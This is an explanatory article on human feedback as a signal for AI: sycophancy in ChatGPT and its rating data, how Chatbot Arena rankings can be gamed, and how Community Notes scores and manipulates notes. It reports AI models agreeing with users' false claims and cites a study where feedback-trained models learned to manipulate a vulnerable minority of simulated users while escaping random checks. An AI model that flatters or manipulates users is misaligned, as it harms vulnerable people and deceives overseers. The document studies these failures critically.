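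Groups of raters differed widely, which the averages don't show. Chatbot Arena is a website where members of the public vote on models' answers to their own questions. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, Arena's visitors favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points. Raters in Community Alignment, a project that samples people in five countries to study their values, favoured the less agreeable answer by 2 points. The Arena figure fits the idea that people reward agreement when they rate answers to their own prompts. But the two sets of ratings differ in many other ways, and a third group, hired crowd workers, favoured agreement most across all kinds of claims.

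Replacing the human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write marking schemes for pleasant-sounding values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 such values because they were likely to cause trouble. Training a small model to display these values led to 3 points more inappropriate agreement than training it to do the opposite.

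They found a larger effect without any training. Many chatbots receive a short profile of the user along with the question. When the researchers placed a matching profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. It rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Another user's profile made little difference.

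OpenAI, by contrast, said in 2025 that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta experiments used invented users and questions designed to elicit agreement, so they show that models are sensitive to a user's profile, but not how often this matters in ordinary use. They also make it harder to blame the April incident on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, since the same update changed how GPT-4o used memory.

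### Who clicks

Any user can rate an answer, but nobody has to, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose that 1,000 people get a flattering answer, which annoys 800 of them and delights 200. If 1 percent of the annoyed users click thumbs-down and 10 percent of the delighted ones click thumbs-up, OpenAI receives 8 thumbs-down and 20 thumbs-up. That means 71 percent of the 28 ratings are positive, although 80 percent of the people who got the answer disliked it.

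If the company knew the two click rates, it could correct for them by counting each complaint 100 times and each compliment 10 times, which recovers the 800 and the 200. But to work out those rates, it would have to know what the users who didn't click thought. It could learn this by asking a random sample of users, provided that most of them replied, but not by collecting more clicks.

Complaints on social media, which alerted OpenAI to the problem, also come from a self-selected group. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines one such group, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Many people found the praise irritating, and some tested the chatbot with ideas they knew were bad. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation,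 wanted its affirmation and found it comforting. If an isolated person clicks thumbs-up, the developer can't tell whether the reply helped them or just agreed with them.

An average can also hide what happens to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

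The experiment used small models and artificial users, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o did the same. However, newer models do adjust to the person they are talking to. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 percent from users who seemed open to it.

OpenAI later examined a sample of ChatGPT conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people. An A/B test on 100,000 typical users would include about 70 such users. Even if the new version harmed all 70, the approval rate would barely change. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the group at risk could be far larger, because by some estimates 5 to 15 percent of people are prone to delusional thinking.

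Some users also give feedback to change the system. Microsoft found this out in March 2016, when it released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from conversations on Twitter. Within a day Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages, some of which repeated what users had told it to say, and Microsoft took it offline. The company had tested Tay with varied groups of people before the release. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee of Microsoft apologised and said that some users had coordinated an attack that exploited a weakness the company had overlooked.

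Tay's failure was public and obvious within hours. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings go through filtering, training and testing before they affect a model, which gives a developer more chances to catch an organised campaign. But a campaign that got through would reach every user, and a developer can tell little about users' motives from individual clicks. OpenAI's accounts do not suggest that anyone manipulated the April feedback, and ordinary users clicking on answers they liked were enough to cause the failure.

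### What OpenAI changed

In its two accounts OpenAI made a long list of promises. The most important was to treat problems of behaviour, including personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was the judgement of testers and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process and improve its A/B tests
- give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback
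- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations
- give users a choice of personalities and find more democratic ways to set the default.

OpenAI has since done some of this. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) explains that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, which resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues later analysed. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. OpenAI's early measurements on real traffic are better evidence, because the model had been trained to do well on a sycophancy score. In those measurements, sycophancy was 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users.

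In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. It had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. Users can now choose a personality, and the collective alignment survey partly fulfilled the promise of democratic input. The contractors on Project Lily look for flattery when they rate replies.

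The promise to let testers' judgement block a release is harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. The company introduced these mainly to prevent harmful actions by a very capable model, so they might not stop one that was merely too agreeable.

OpenAI still uses users' reactions in training. GPT-5 launched with a router, software that decides which model answers a question, and OpenAI trains the router partly on which responses users prefer and when they switch models.

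By November 2025 the company also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT. The parents of one Californian teenager allege that the chatbot contributed to his suicide. He had begun discussing suicide with it in March, before HH came out, so the failure they allege is not limited to that update. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died.

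Some users disliked the less flattering GPT-5 and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a list of goals that included raising the number of daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

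## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by public vote

Chatbot Arena lets anyone vote on models from many companies and publishes the resulting ranking, whereas OpenAI collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only on its own models and keeps them private. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena.

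Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe how a vote, or "battle", works:

1. A visitor types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models of its own choosing.
2. The answers appear side by side under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation.
3. The visitor votes for A, for B, for a tie, or for "both are bad".
4. The site reveals the models' names.

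Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which OpenAI also used for InstructGPT's reward model. Unlike a simple win rate, the formula accounts for how strong each model's opponents were. On Arena's scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time, and a 10-point lead only 51 percent.

### Who votes, and on what

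Voters volunteer, and most have some interest in comparing AI models. Nobody tells them what makes a good answer. Chen and colleagues counted almost 492,000 voters between May 2023 and August 2024, treating each network address as one voter. The most active 1 percent cast 22 percent of the votes analysed.

Many visitors are software developers, and the prompts reflect this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) says that puzzles and mathematics may be overrepresented, along with favourites such as how many r's are in "strawberry". In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24 percent in April 2023 to 44 percent in January 2025. In November 2025 LMArena classed about a third of prompts as hard and 5.5 percent as expert-level, according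 to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

A high rank therefore means that people like these preferred a model's answers to questions like these.

Every major AI lab uses the ranking, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). Ranking first is good publicity. The ranking can also influence which version of a model a lab releases, because developers often end up with several that are about equally good overall and may choose the one with a clear lead on Arena.

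### Llama 4 and the private tests

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. But Arena ranked an experimental version of one of them, Maverick, that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. The Arena team said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The team published more than 2,000 battle results for public review and added the downloadable version to the site.

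Later that month, Singh and colleagues estimated that Meta had tested 27 private models on the main site before the launch, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google had tested 10, and academic labs had tested none. The researchers had collected battles from the site between January and March and asked each anonymous model who had made it, which is an approximate method. A developer could see the score of every private variant and publish only the best.

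Singh and several of the other researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. They began the study because one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Suppose each variant has a true score of 1,300 and gets 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, against equally strong opponents. Over 1,000 votes, chance typically shifts the win rate by about 1.6 percentage points, or 11 points on Arena's scale. Some variants will therefore score above 1,300 and others below. The table gives the average score of the luckiest one:

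| Variants tested | Best score, 1,000 votes each | Best score, 4,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 10 | 1,317 | 1,308 |
| 27 | 1,322 | 1,311 |
| 50 | 1,325 | 1,312 |

A rival with one equally good model would expect to score 1,300 and rank lower.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this gap was within the published margins of error. That is correct, since two identical models with those margins would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from that error, while one who submits a single model is as likely to lose as to gain.

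The size of the benefit is in dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the table's figure for 50 variants with 4,000 votes each.

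LMArena also pointed out that the advantage fades as new votes come in. If the best of the ten variants in the example gets 3,000 more votes after its release, the 17 points it gained by luck shrink to about 4. But by then the developer may already have announced the model's rank.

New votes correct only the part of a score that came from luck. If a developer's variants really differ, it can keep the one that Arena's voters like best, and that advantage lasts. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model, for example, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena considers it a proper use of a benchmark to help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if Arena's voters want the same things as a model's eventual users, but the Llama 4 episode shows that a developer can also build a version just for the voters.

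### Who gets the battles and the data

Each battle gives a developer a new prompt from a real user, and some developers received far more prompts than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34 percent of all battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3 percent. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent.

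LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest labs often had several of the best. It also accused the researchers of undercounting open models, which it put at 40.9 percent. The counts differ mostly because Singh and colleagues listed models with downloadable weights (29.7 percent) separately from fully open-source ones (8.9 percent), which together come to 38.6 percent.

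To find out what the data was worth, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
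|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 percent in relative terms, while general knowledge did not improve. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment did not measure performance in the public vote. The objection is fair, but ArenaHard's rankings usually match Arena's very closely, so some gain in the public vote seems likely. Prompts also recur on Arena, where 7.3 percent of those that Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

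### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every variant and to limit each developer to a few private tests, for example three at a time. LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer. It also said it had tested nine such models for Cohere since January 2025.

Arena did change several rules. Since July 2025 it has given less weight to frequent pairings when calculating scores, and since September it has removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. If the votes for a model date from before its release, Arena also labels the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names.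 Arena now promises a public list of every model it retires from battles.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also deals with the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score published before a model's release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested.

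Developers can still test several variants in private, see the results and withdraw any they do not like. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with those developers. The "preliminary" label indicates that a score may change, but not how many other variants the developer tried.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Even without private testing, first place can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined a public set of 57,477 Arena votes. The researchers estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, because trying every combination of votes to remove would have taken far too long. They then removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead and recalculated all the scores.

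Removing two votes, or 0.003 percent, was enough to change the leader. In both, the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. According to the formula, GPT-4 was very likely to win these battles, and a surprising result moves a score more than an expected one. Without the two defeats, it overtook the leader, another version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released less than three months after it.

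The two versions were almost tied, so the finding does not mean that two votes could put a weak model on top. Huang and colleagues also chose the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. When they instead removed 1 percent of the votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. Arena's official ranks treat models with overlapping margins of error as tied, and changing the group in first place required removing 29 votes. Basketball rankings are similarly fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

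The ranking on a smaller test called MT-bench was much harder to change. Replacing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7 percent. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because experts voted, on 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compared only six models, and a ranking is harder to change when the gaps between models are wider. Huang and colleagues' result is a good reason to ignore a difference of a few points between the top models, whether experts or the public voted.

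Other researchers have shown that people who vote dishonestly can also move models up or down the ranking.

### Voters who become harder to please

Honest voters' judgements can change too. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on models that stayed the same, such as dated versions that a company had promised not to alter. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of people who answered "both are bad" about the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that were compared often both early and late in this period, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

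The rise was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts, so harder prompts alone do not seem to explain it. It also appeared when the researchers compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair at different times. Later newcomers were harsher than earlier ones from their first recorded vote. The data did not include the text of the prompts, so the researchers may have missed some change in what people asked.

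Chen and colleagues think voters expect more as AI in general improves. They cannot tell whether voters want better answers or have become quicker to spot flaws. In 2024, when voters picked a winner, they still chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the beginning.

This makes approval rates from different years hard to compare. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against one from May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers in 20.6 percent of all battles in the later month, compared with 19.4 percent in the earlier one. A company that sees fewer thumbs-up clicks could likewise conclude that its chatbot had got worse when its users had become more demanding.

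One way to correct for this drift is to keep some unchanged models in the test. Chen and colleagues measured the monthly drift on other models' battles and subtracted it from each model's own results. With this correction, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

Arena's scores depend on comparisons, so rising standards affect them much less, but the scores are less reliable over long periods. If a model from 2023 has a score of 1,100 and one from 2026 has 1,500, the formula implies odds of ten to one in favour of the newer model, but voters may never have compared the two directly. In that case, the figure depends on a chain of comparisons between other models, over years in which people's prompts changed. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, retiring one of four models halfway through such a shift changed the ranking. A gap between two current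 models is more reliable if voters often compare them directly.

### Style control and Arena today

People tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers, so a model can gain points through presentation. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced "style control" to adjust for this (LMSYS, 2024). The method estimates how much an answer's length and its number of headings, bold phrases and list items each help it win, and separates those effects from the model's score.

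Suppose a model wins 60 percent of its battles against a rival, which gives it a lead of about 70 points. If the calculation attributes 40 of those points to longer answers, the remaining 30 correspond to a win rate of 54 percent. When the group first applied the method, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose. The adjusted ranking is now the default for text, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led it in late October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

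The correction is imperfect because the extra material in a longer answer may make it better. It also adjusts only for the features it measures, which don't include flattery. In August 2025 LMArena stopped using style control by default for search tools, after noticing that style affected votes on those tools differently.

On 8 October 2026 Arena added an alignment ranking, which covers whether models take actions the user did not ask for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that several OpenAI models were near the top of the first, provisional list and that Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

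The same day, Arena announced that it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Visitors still vote for free, and the company makes its money by selling detailed evaluations based on their feedback, which were bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. Its customers include AI developers, so it has a financial interest in pleasing some of the companies it ranks. When it became a company in 2025, it promised to stay neutral. Outsiders can partly check this because Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, but Singh and colleagues found that the published data left out the private tests.

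## Community Notes: moderation by volunteers on X and Meta

Community Notes volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts on the social network X and rate each other's corrections. X displays a correction underneath the post if volunteers who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Twitter, as X was then called, began testing the scheme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Meta has since copied it for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

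For more than four years, the volunteers judged only notes written by other people. Since September 2025 they have also judged notes written by AI systems, and by the summer of 2026 these systems were writing more than half of the notes that X displayed. In Baum and Laux's terms, the volunteers are "in the loop" because no note appears unless enough of them approve it.

### How a note gets from draft to display

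X accepts people as Community Notes contributors if they have used the network for at least six months, have a verified phone number and have kept to its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). At first they can only rate notes, a probation that Twitter introduced in 2022. They start with a score of zero, gain points by reliably identifying which notes are helpful and which are not, and can write notes once they reach five. Contributors whose notes repeatedly end up rated "not helpful" can temporarily lose the right to write. X judges ratings against the crowd's eventual verdict on each note, so the rule favours people who are good at predicting that verdict.

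*Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) describes a higher rank, "Top Writer", for people who have a writing score of at least ten and have had raters find at least 4 percent of their notes helpful. Top writers can see which posts users want a note on. Only 3.5 percent of the people writing notes in June 2026 qualified, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X.

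A note on X then goes through these stages:

1. A contributor writes it, and only other contributors can see it.
2. They rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and tick reasons such as good sources or biased language.
3. Software recalculates the scores about once an hour. Most notes stay in a category called "Needs More Ratings".
4. If a note's score is high enough, X waits at least another half hour for more ratings and then shows the note to everyone.
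5. For two weeks, new ratings can take the note down or bring it back. After that X usually fixes its status for good.

Meta's rules are similar to X's. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, contributors must be over 18, and their ratings start to count only after they have rated ten notes. Each note can be up to 500 characters long and must link to a source. The author of a post cannot remove a note from it, but can ask for different contributors to review the note.

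### The bridging algorithm

Nobody tells the software anything about a contributor's politics. It works out who usually disagrees with whom from the ratings, which it records as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. For every rater u and note n, it predicts a rating:

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

- μ is a global mean, the same for every rating.
- i(u) is the rater's generosity. Some people mark nearly everything helpful.
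- i(n) is the note's own term. It measures how helpful people find the note after the software has allowed for everything else.
- f(u) and f(n) are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, each a single positive or negative number. If both have the same sign, their product raises the prediction. If the signs differ, it lowers it.

The software looks for the values that best fit the ratings people have actually given. As Laprevotte (2026) sets out in *Needs More Ratings*, it minimises the sum of the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values:

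0.15 × (μ² + i(u)² + i(n)²) + 0.03 × (f(u)² + f(n)²)

The Community Notes algorithm estimates viewpoints for about three million notes and one and a half million raters at once. Two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways get viewpoints of opposite sign. In X's main model, a note can appear only if its helpfulness score, after accounting for viewpoints, is at least 0.40 and its own viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

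Suppose that 100 people rate two notes. Eighty belong to one camp, with a viewpoint of +1, and 20 to the other, with a viewpoint of −1. The mean and each person's generosity add up to 0.20. To keep the arithmetic short, the table ignores the penalty:

| | Average rating, camp of 80 | Average rating, camp of 20 | Average of all 100 | Note's viewpoint | Note's own term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
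| Broad note | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |

For the partisan note, the formula has to produce 0.20 + i + f = 1.00 in the large camp and 0.20 + i − f = 0.10 in the small one. Adding the two equations gives i = 0.35, and f is then 0.45. The partisan note has the higher average rating, but it falls short of 0.40 and stays hidden, while the broad note appears. (With the penalty, the two terms would be about 0.31 and 0.44, so the result is the same.)

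The sizes of the camps do not affect this calculation, so the larger camp could not raise its note's term by recruiting more supporters. If everyone in the small camp rated the note 0, the note's term would be 0.30 even if everyone in the larger camp supported it. Polis, the tool used for Anthropic's public constitution, serves the same purpose but sorts people into separate groups, whereas this formula places everyone on one scale.

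The penalty makes it harder for a note with few ratings to pass. Laprevotte calculates that it works like adding about nine imaginary ratings from people who found the note no better than expected. A note needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40 if raters score it 0.50 higher than the rest of the formula predicts, and nine if they score it 0.80 higher.

Oddly, it can also cause a favourable rating to push a note below the bar. A note with 40 ratings that average 0.49 above expectation has a term of 0.4002. If a rater for whom the formula predicted 0.8 then marks it helpful, that rating is only 0.2 above expectation, and the note's term falls to 0.396.

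X has added rules on top of the formula. A note needs a minimum surplus of helpful ratings over unhelpful ones. It has to meet a higher threshold if an unexpected number of people call it incorrect, including people the software did not expect to do so (X, 2025). X also uses a second model to spot notes likely to lose their status soon after appearing. In March 2025 it could delay these notes for up to 180 minutes, though Laprevotte now gives a range of 30 to 60 minutes.

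X also runs other versions of the model for particular topics, languages other than English, and countries that joined recently. A newer version, which X calls the Gaussian scorer, can approve notes with fewer ratings. Notes can therefore now be displayed without reaching the 0.40 threshold. When Laprevotte rebuilt the main model, only 59 percent of the notes that X had displayed met the model's two conditions.

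### Meta replaces its American fact-checkers

From December 2016 Meta paid independent organisations to check suspicious posts. When they judged a post false, Meta labelled it and showed it to fewer people. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and announced that notes would replace them in the United States. Tests began that March. Three weeks later the first notes appeared in public and the American fact-checking programme closed, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026).

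A volunteer note is weaker than a fact-checker's verdict was, because it does not reduce a post's reach. But volunteers can correct politicians, whose posts Meta had told its fact-checkers not to check. Meta still removes falsehoods that are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes, and paid moderators still help enforce its other rules.

The change also affects the sources that volunteers use. Stewart and colleagues cite a finding by the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es that 12 percent of notes citing a professional fact-check reached the public, compared with 8.3 percent of all notes. About 73 percent of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network received money from Meta. If some of them close, volunteers will have fewer fact-checks to cite, although most notes don't cite any.

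In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. People there can sign up as contributors, but the public will not see notes during the test, and fact-checkers will continue their work. Meta says it hopes to end the fact-checking programme there once it is confident that notes work well.

Meta had asked its Oversight Board, a body it funds to review its content decisions, which countries to leave out of the expansion of Community Notes. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March, advised Meta to omit countries in crisis or conflict and those with a history of organised disinformation. It also advised omitting repressive countries until Meta could show that contributors' identities were safe.

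One of the Board's warnings is that a single viewpoint number cannot represent all the divisions in a country where religion, language and caste divide people as well as party. X's formula gives each person one such number, and Meta has given the Board no sign that its own formula is different. If the two main political camps share a prejudice against a religious minority, both may approve a misleading note about that minority, and the software will count their agreement as a consensus across the political divide.

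In its formal reply, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta said it would implement the Board's recommendation in part. It promised to consider the criteria and keep the Board informed. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) complains that Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries.

### Accuracy and effects on sharing

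There is good evidence that the notes people see are usually right, at least on COVID-19 and vaccines. Allen and colleagues (2024) examined notes on these subjects, and Miller and colleagues report that 97 percent of those notes were entirely accurate. Other researchers have found that readers trust notes more than bare warning labels, largely because a note explains what is wrong with the post.

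Notes also reduce sharing. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) measured a 46 percent drop in reposts after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found that spread fell by 62 percent on average and that the odds of an author deleting the post roughly doubled.

These figures describe what happens after a post receives a note. According to studies that Laprevotte cites, about 80 percent of the engagement with a post has historically come before its note. If the same is true of reposts, a 46 percent cut in those made after the note prevents only about 9 percent of all reposts. This helps explain why another study by Chuai and colleagues found that introducing Community Notes had only a limited effect on engagement with misinformation across the whole network.

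### Few notes, and late ones

According to Laprevotte, X displays about 9 percent of the notes that people and AI systems propose, on average 26 hours after the post. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 48,295 English notes on health posts up to October 2025. Raters had found 4,874 of them (10.1 percent) helpful and 1,462 not helpful, and the other 87 percent had no verdict. In early figures from September 2025, Meta said it had published about 6 percent of the 15,000 notes its contributors had written.

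Many notes are not displayed because too few people have rated them, though many others may be wrong or unnecessary. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had met every condition of the main model except the 0.40 threshold. A third of them would have passed if more people had rated them in the same way. Waiting rarely helps, because ratings fall off quickly. Among the older notes in this group, 44 percent received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

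Delay matters most in an emergency. The think tank Demos concluded that Community Notes had failed to counter the false information that fuelled riots in Britain in the summer of 2024. One reason was that users could see hardly any notes during the riots, as VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* recounts.

The number of contributors also varies greatly by language. Stewart and colleagues sorted 671,358 notes by language and found that the scheme had caught on in some communities but failed in others. A false post in a language with few contributors may never get a note.

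### False claims that divide people

More raters would not help a note that one side rejects. The "partisan" note in the table above might be an accurate correction of a false story about election fraud. If supporters of the story rate it unhelpful, the formula cannot distinguish it from a slanted note that they are right to reject. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) argues that the scheme's design leaves divisive posts uncorrected. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that 74 percent of accurate notes on election misinformation had not received enough agreement to appear.

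Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, reported on posts on X that made false claims about the elections. It found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1 percent of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 posts carried a note, which implies a total of nearly 190 if both figures count posts. One false post claimed that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. X's owner, Elon Musk, had made at least four of the false claims, none of which carried a note. X did not respond to a request for comment.

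NewsGuard chose the posts, so the figure does not apply to every false claim on X. It also does not show why the notes were missing. Perhaps nobody wrote any, or perhaps contributors wrote good ones that were never published.

In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, an article for the news site Indicator, Mantzarlis (2026) looked for corrective notes on posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. He found notes on 20.5 percent of the posts on X but only 3.0 percent of those on Instagram. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud.

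Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts on a given day as it did under the American fact-checking programme. It added that its scheme is newer than X's and needs time.

Another objection is that AFP's choices are not a neutral benchmark. Its journalists pick claims they think important and can check, while volunteers pick whatever bothers them. Counting how many posts with notes AFP had checked might instead make the fact-checkers look bad. AFP also has an interest in the outcome, because it took part in Meta's fact-checking programme and still does outside the United States. But the missing notes on vaccine claims are still a failure, and this objection does not obviously explain why Instagram did so much worse than X.

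In its reply, Meta counts posts without regard to their content. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reviewed 6,519 notes from the month before the midterms and found that about a quarter concerned American politics. Some corrected politicians, but many were not fact-checks and added unnecessary context or an opinion.

Comparisons of volume can also mislead in the other direction. Mündges compares the roughly 50,000 notes that Meta had published in the United States by September 2026 with the 49 million pieces of content that carried fact-checking labels in the EU during 2025. He acknowledges that most of the gap probably comes from software that applied each fact-check to copies of the same claim. Meta's current rules also allow a note to appear on near-identical posts if contributors agree that it fits.

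Outsiders cannot easily settle these questions for Meta because it publishes much less than X, which releases its code, notes and ratings. Meta told the Oversight Board it planned to publish similar data, but in November 2026 it still offered only a page with about 40 recent notes. Mantzarlis had to collect his sample from the data feed behind that page.

### Organised voting

Contributors do not always rate in good faith. An early study of Birdwatch found that they were more likely to challenge posts by people on the other political side. The formula corrects for one-sided rating, but it is less effective against people who coordinate. In simulations by Truong and colleagues (2025), an organised minority of 5 to 20 percent of raters could keep the notes they targeted from appearing. Selvam and colleagues (2026), several of whom work on Community Notes, showed that accounts can also get notes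 shown by building up rating histories on both sides and then pretending to agree.

Some people have asked their followers to vote notes down. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on X that contributors rated helpful within about three hours. The owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked subscribers to vote against it, and about a day later the note lost its "helpful" status. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but does not prove it. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, found at least 20 other such appeals on this channel and one other.

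### AI systems that write notes

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in July 2025 and admitted the first one that September. Anyone can set one up. The developer registers an account and receives a feed of posts that people have requested notes on or asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check. The AI writer then researches each claim and drafts a note.

X checks a new AI writer's 50 latest notes before raters see any of its work. At least 95 percent must have working links, at least 98 percent must pass an abuse test, and enough must score well on a model that predicts, from past ratings, whether people will find a note helpful. After that, raters see the notes labelled as AI-written, and the same formula decides which ones appear.

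X limits how many notes each AI writer may submit according to its record:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / all notes

The count leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict. An AI writer with 15 helpful and 5 unhelpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10 percent and may submit 50 notes a day, while one with a hit rate of 20 percent may submit 500. Of the 65 accounts that had started this process, 32 had published a note for rating and 19 were still active when Miller and colleagues counted.

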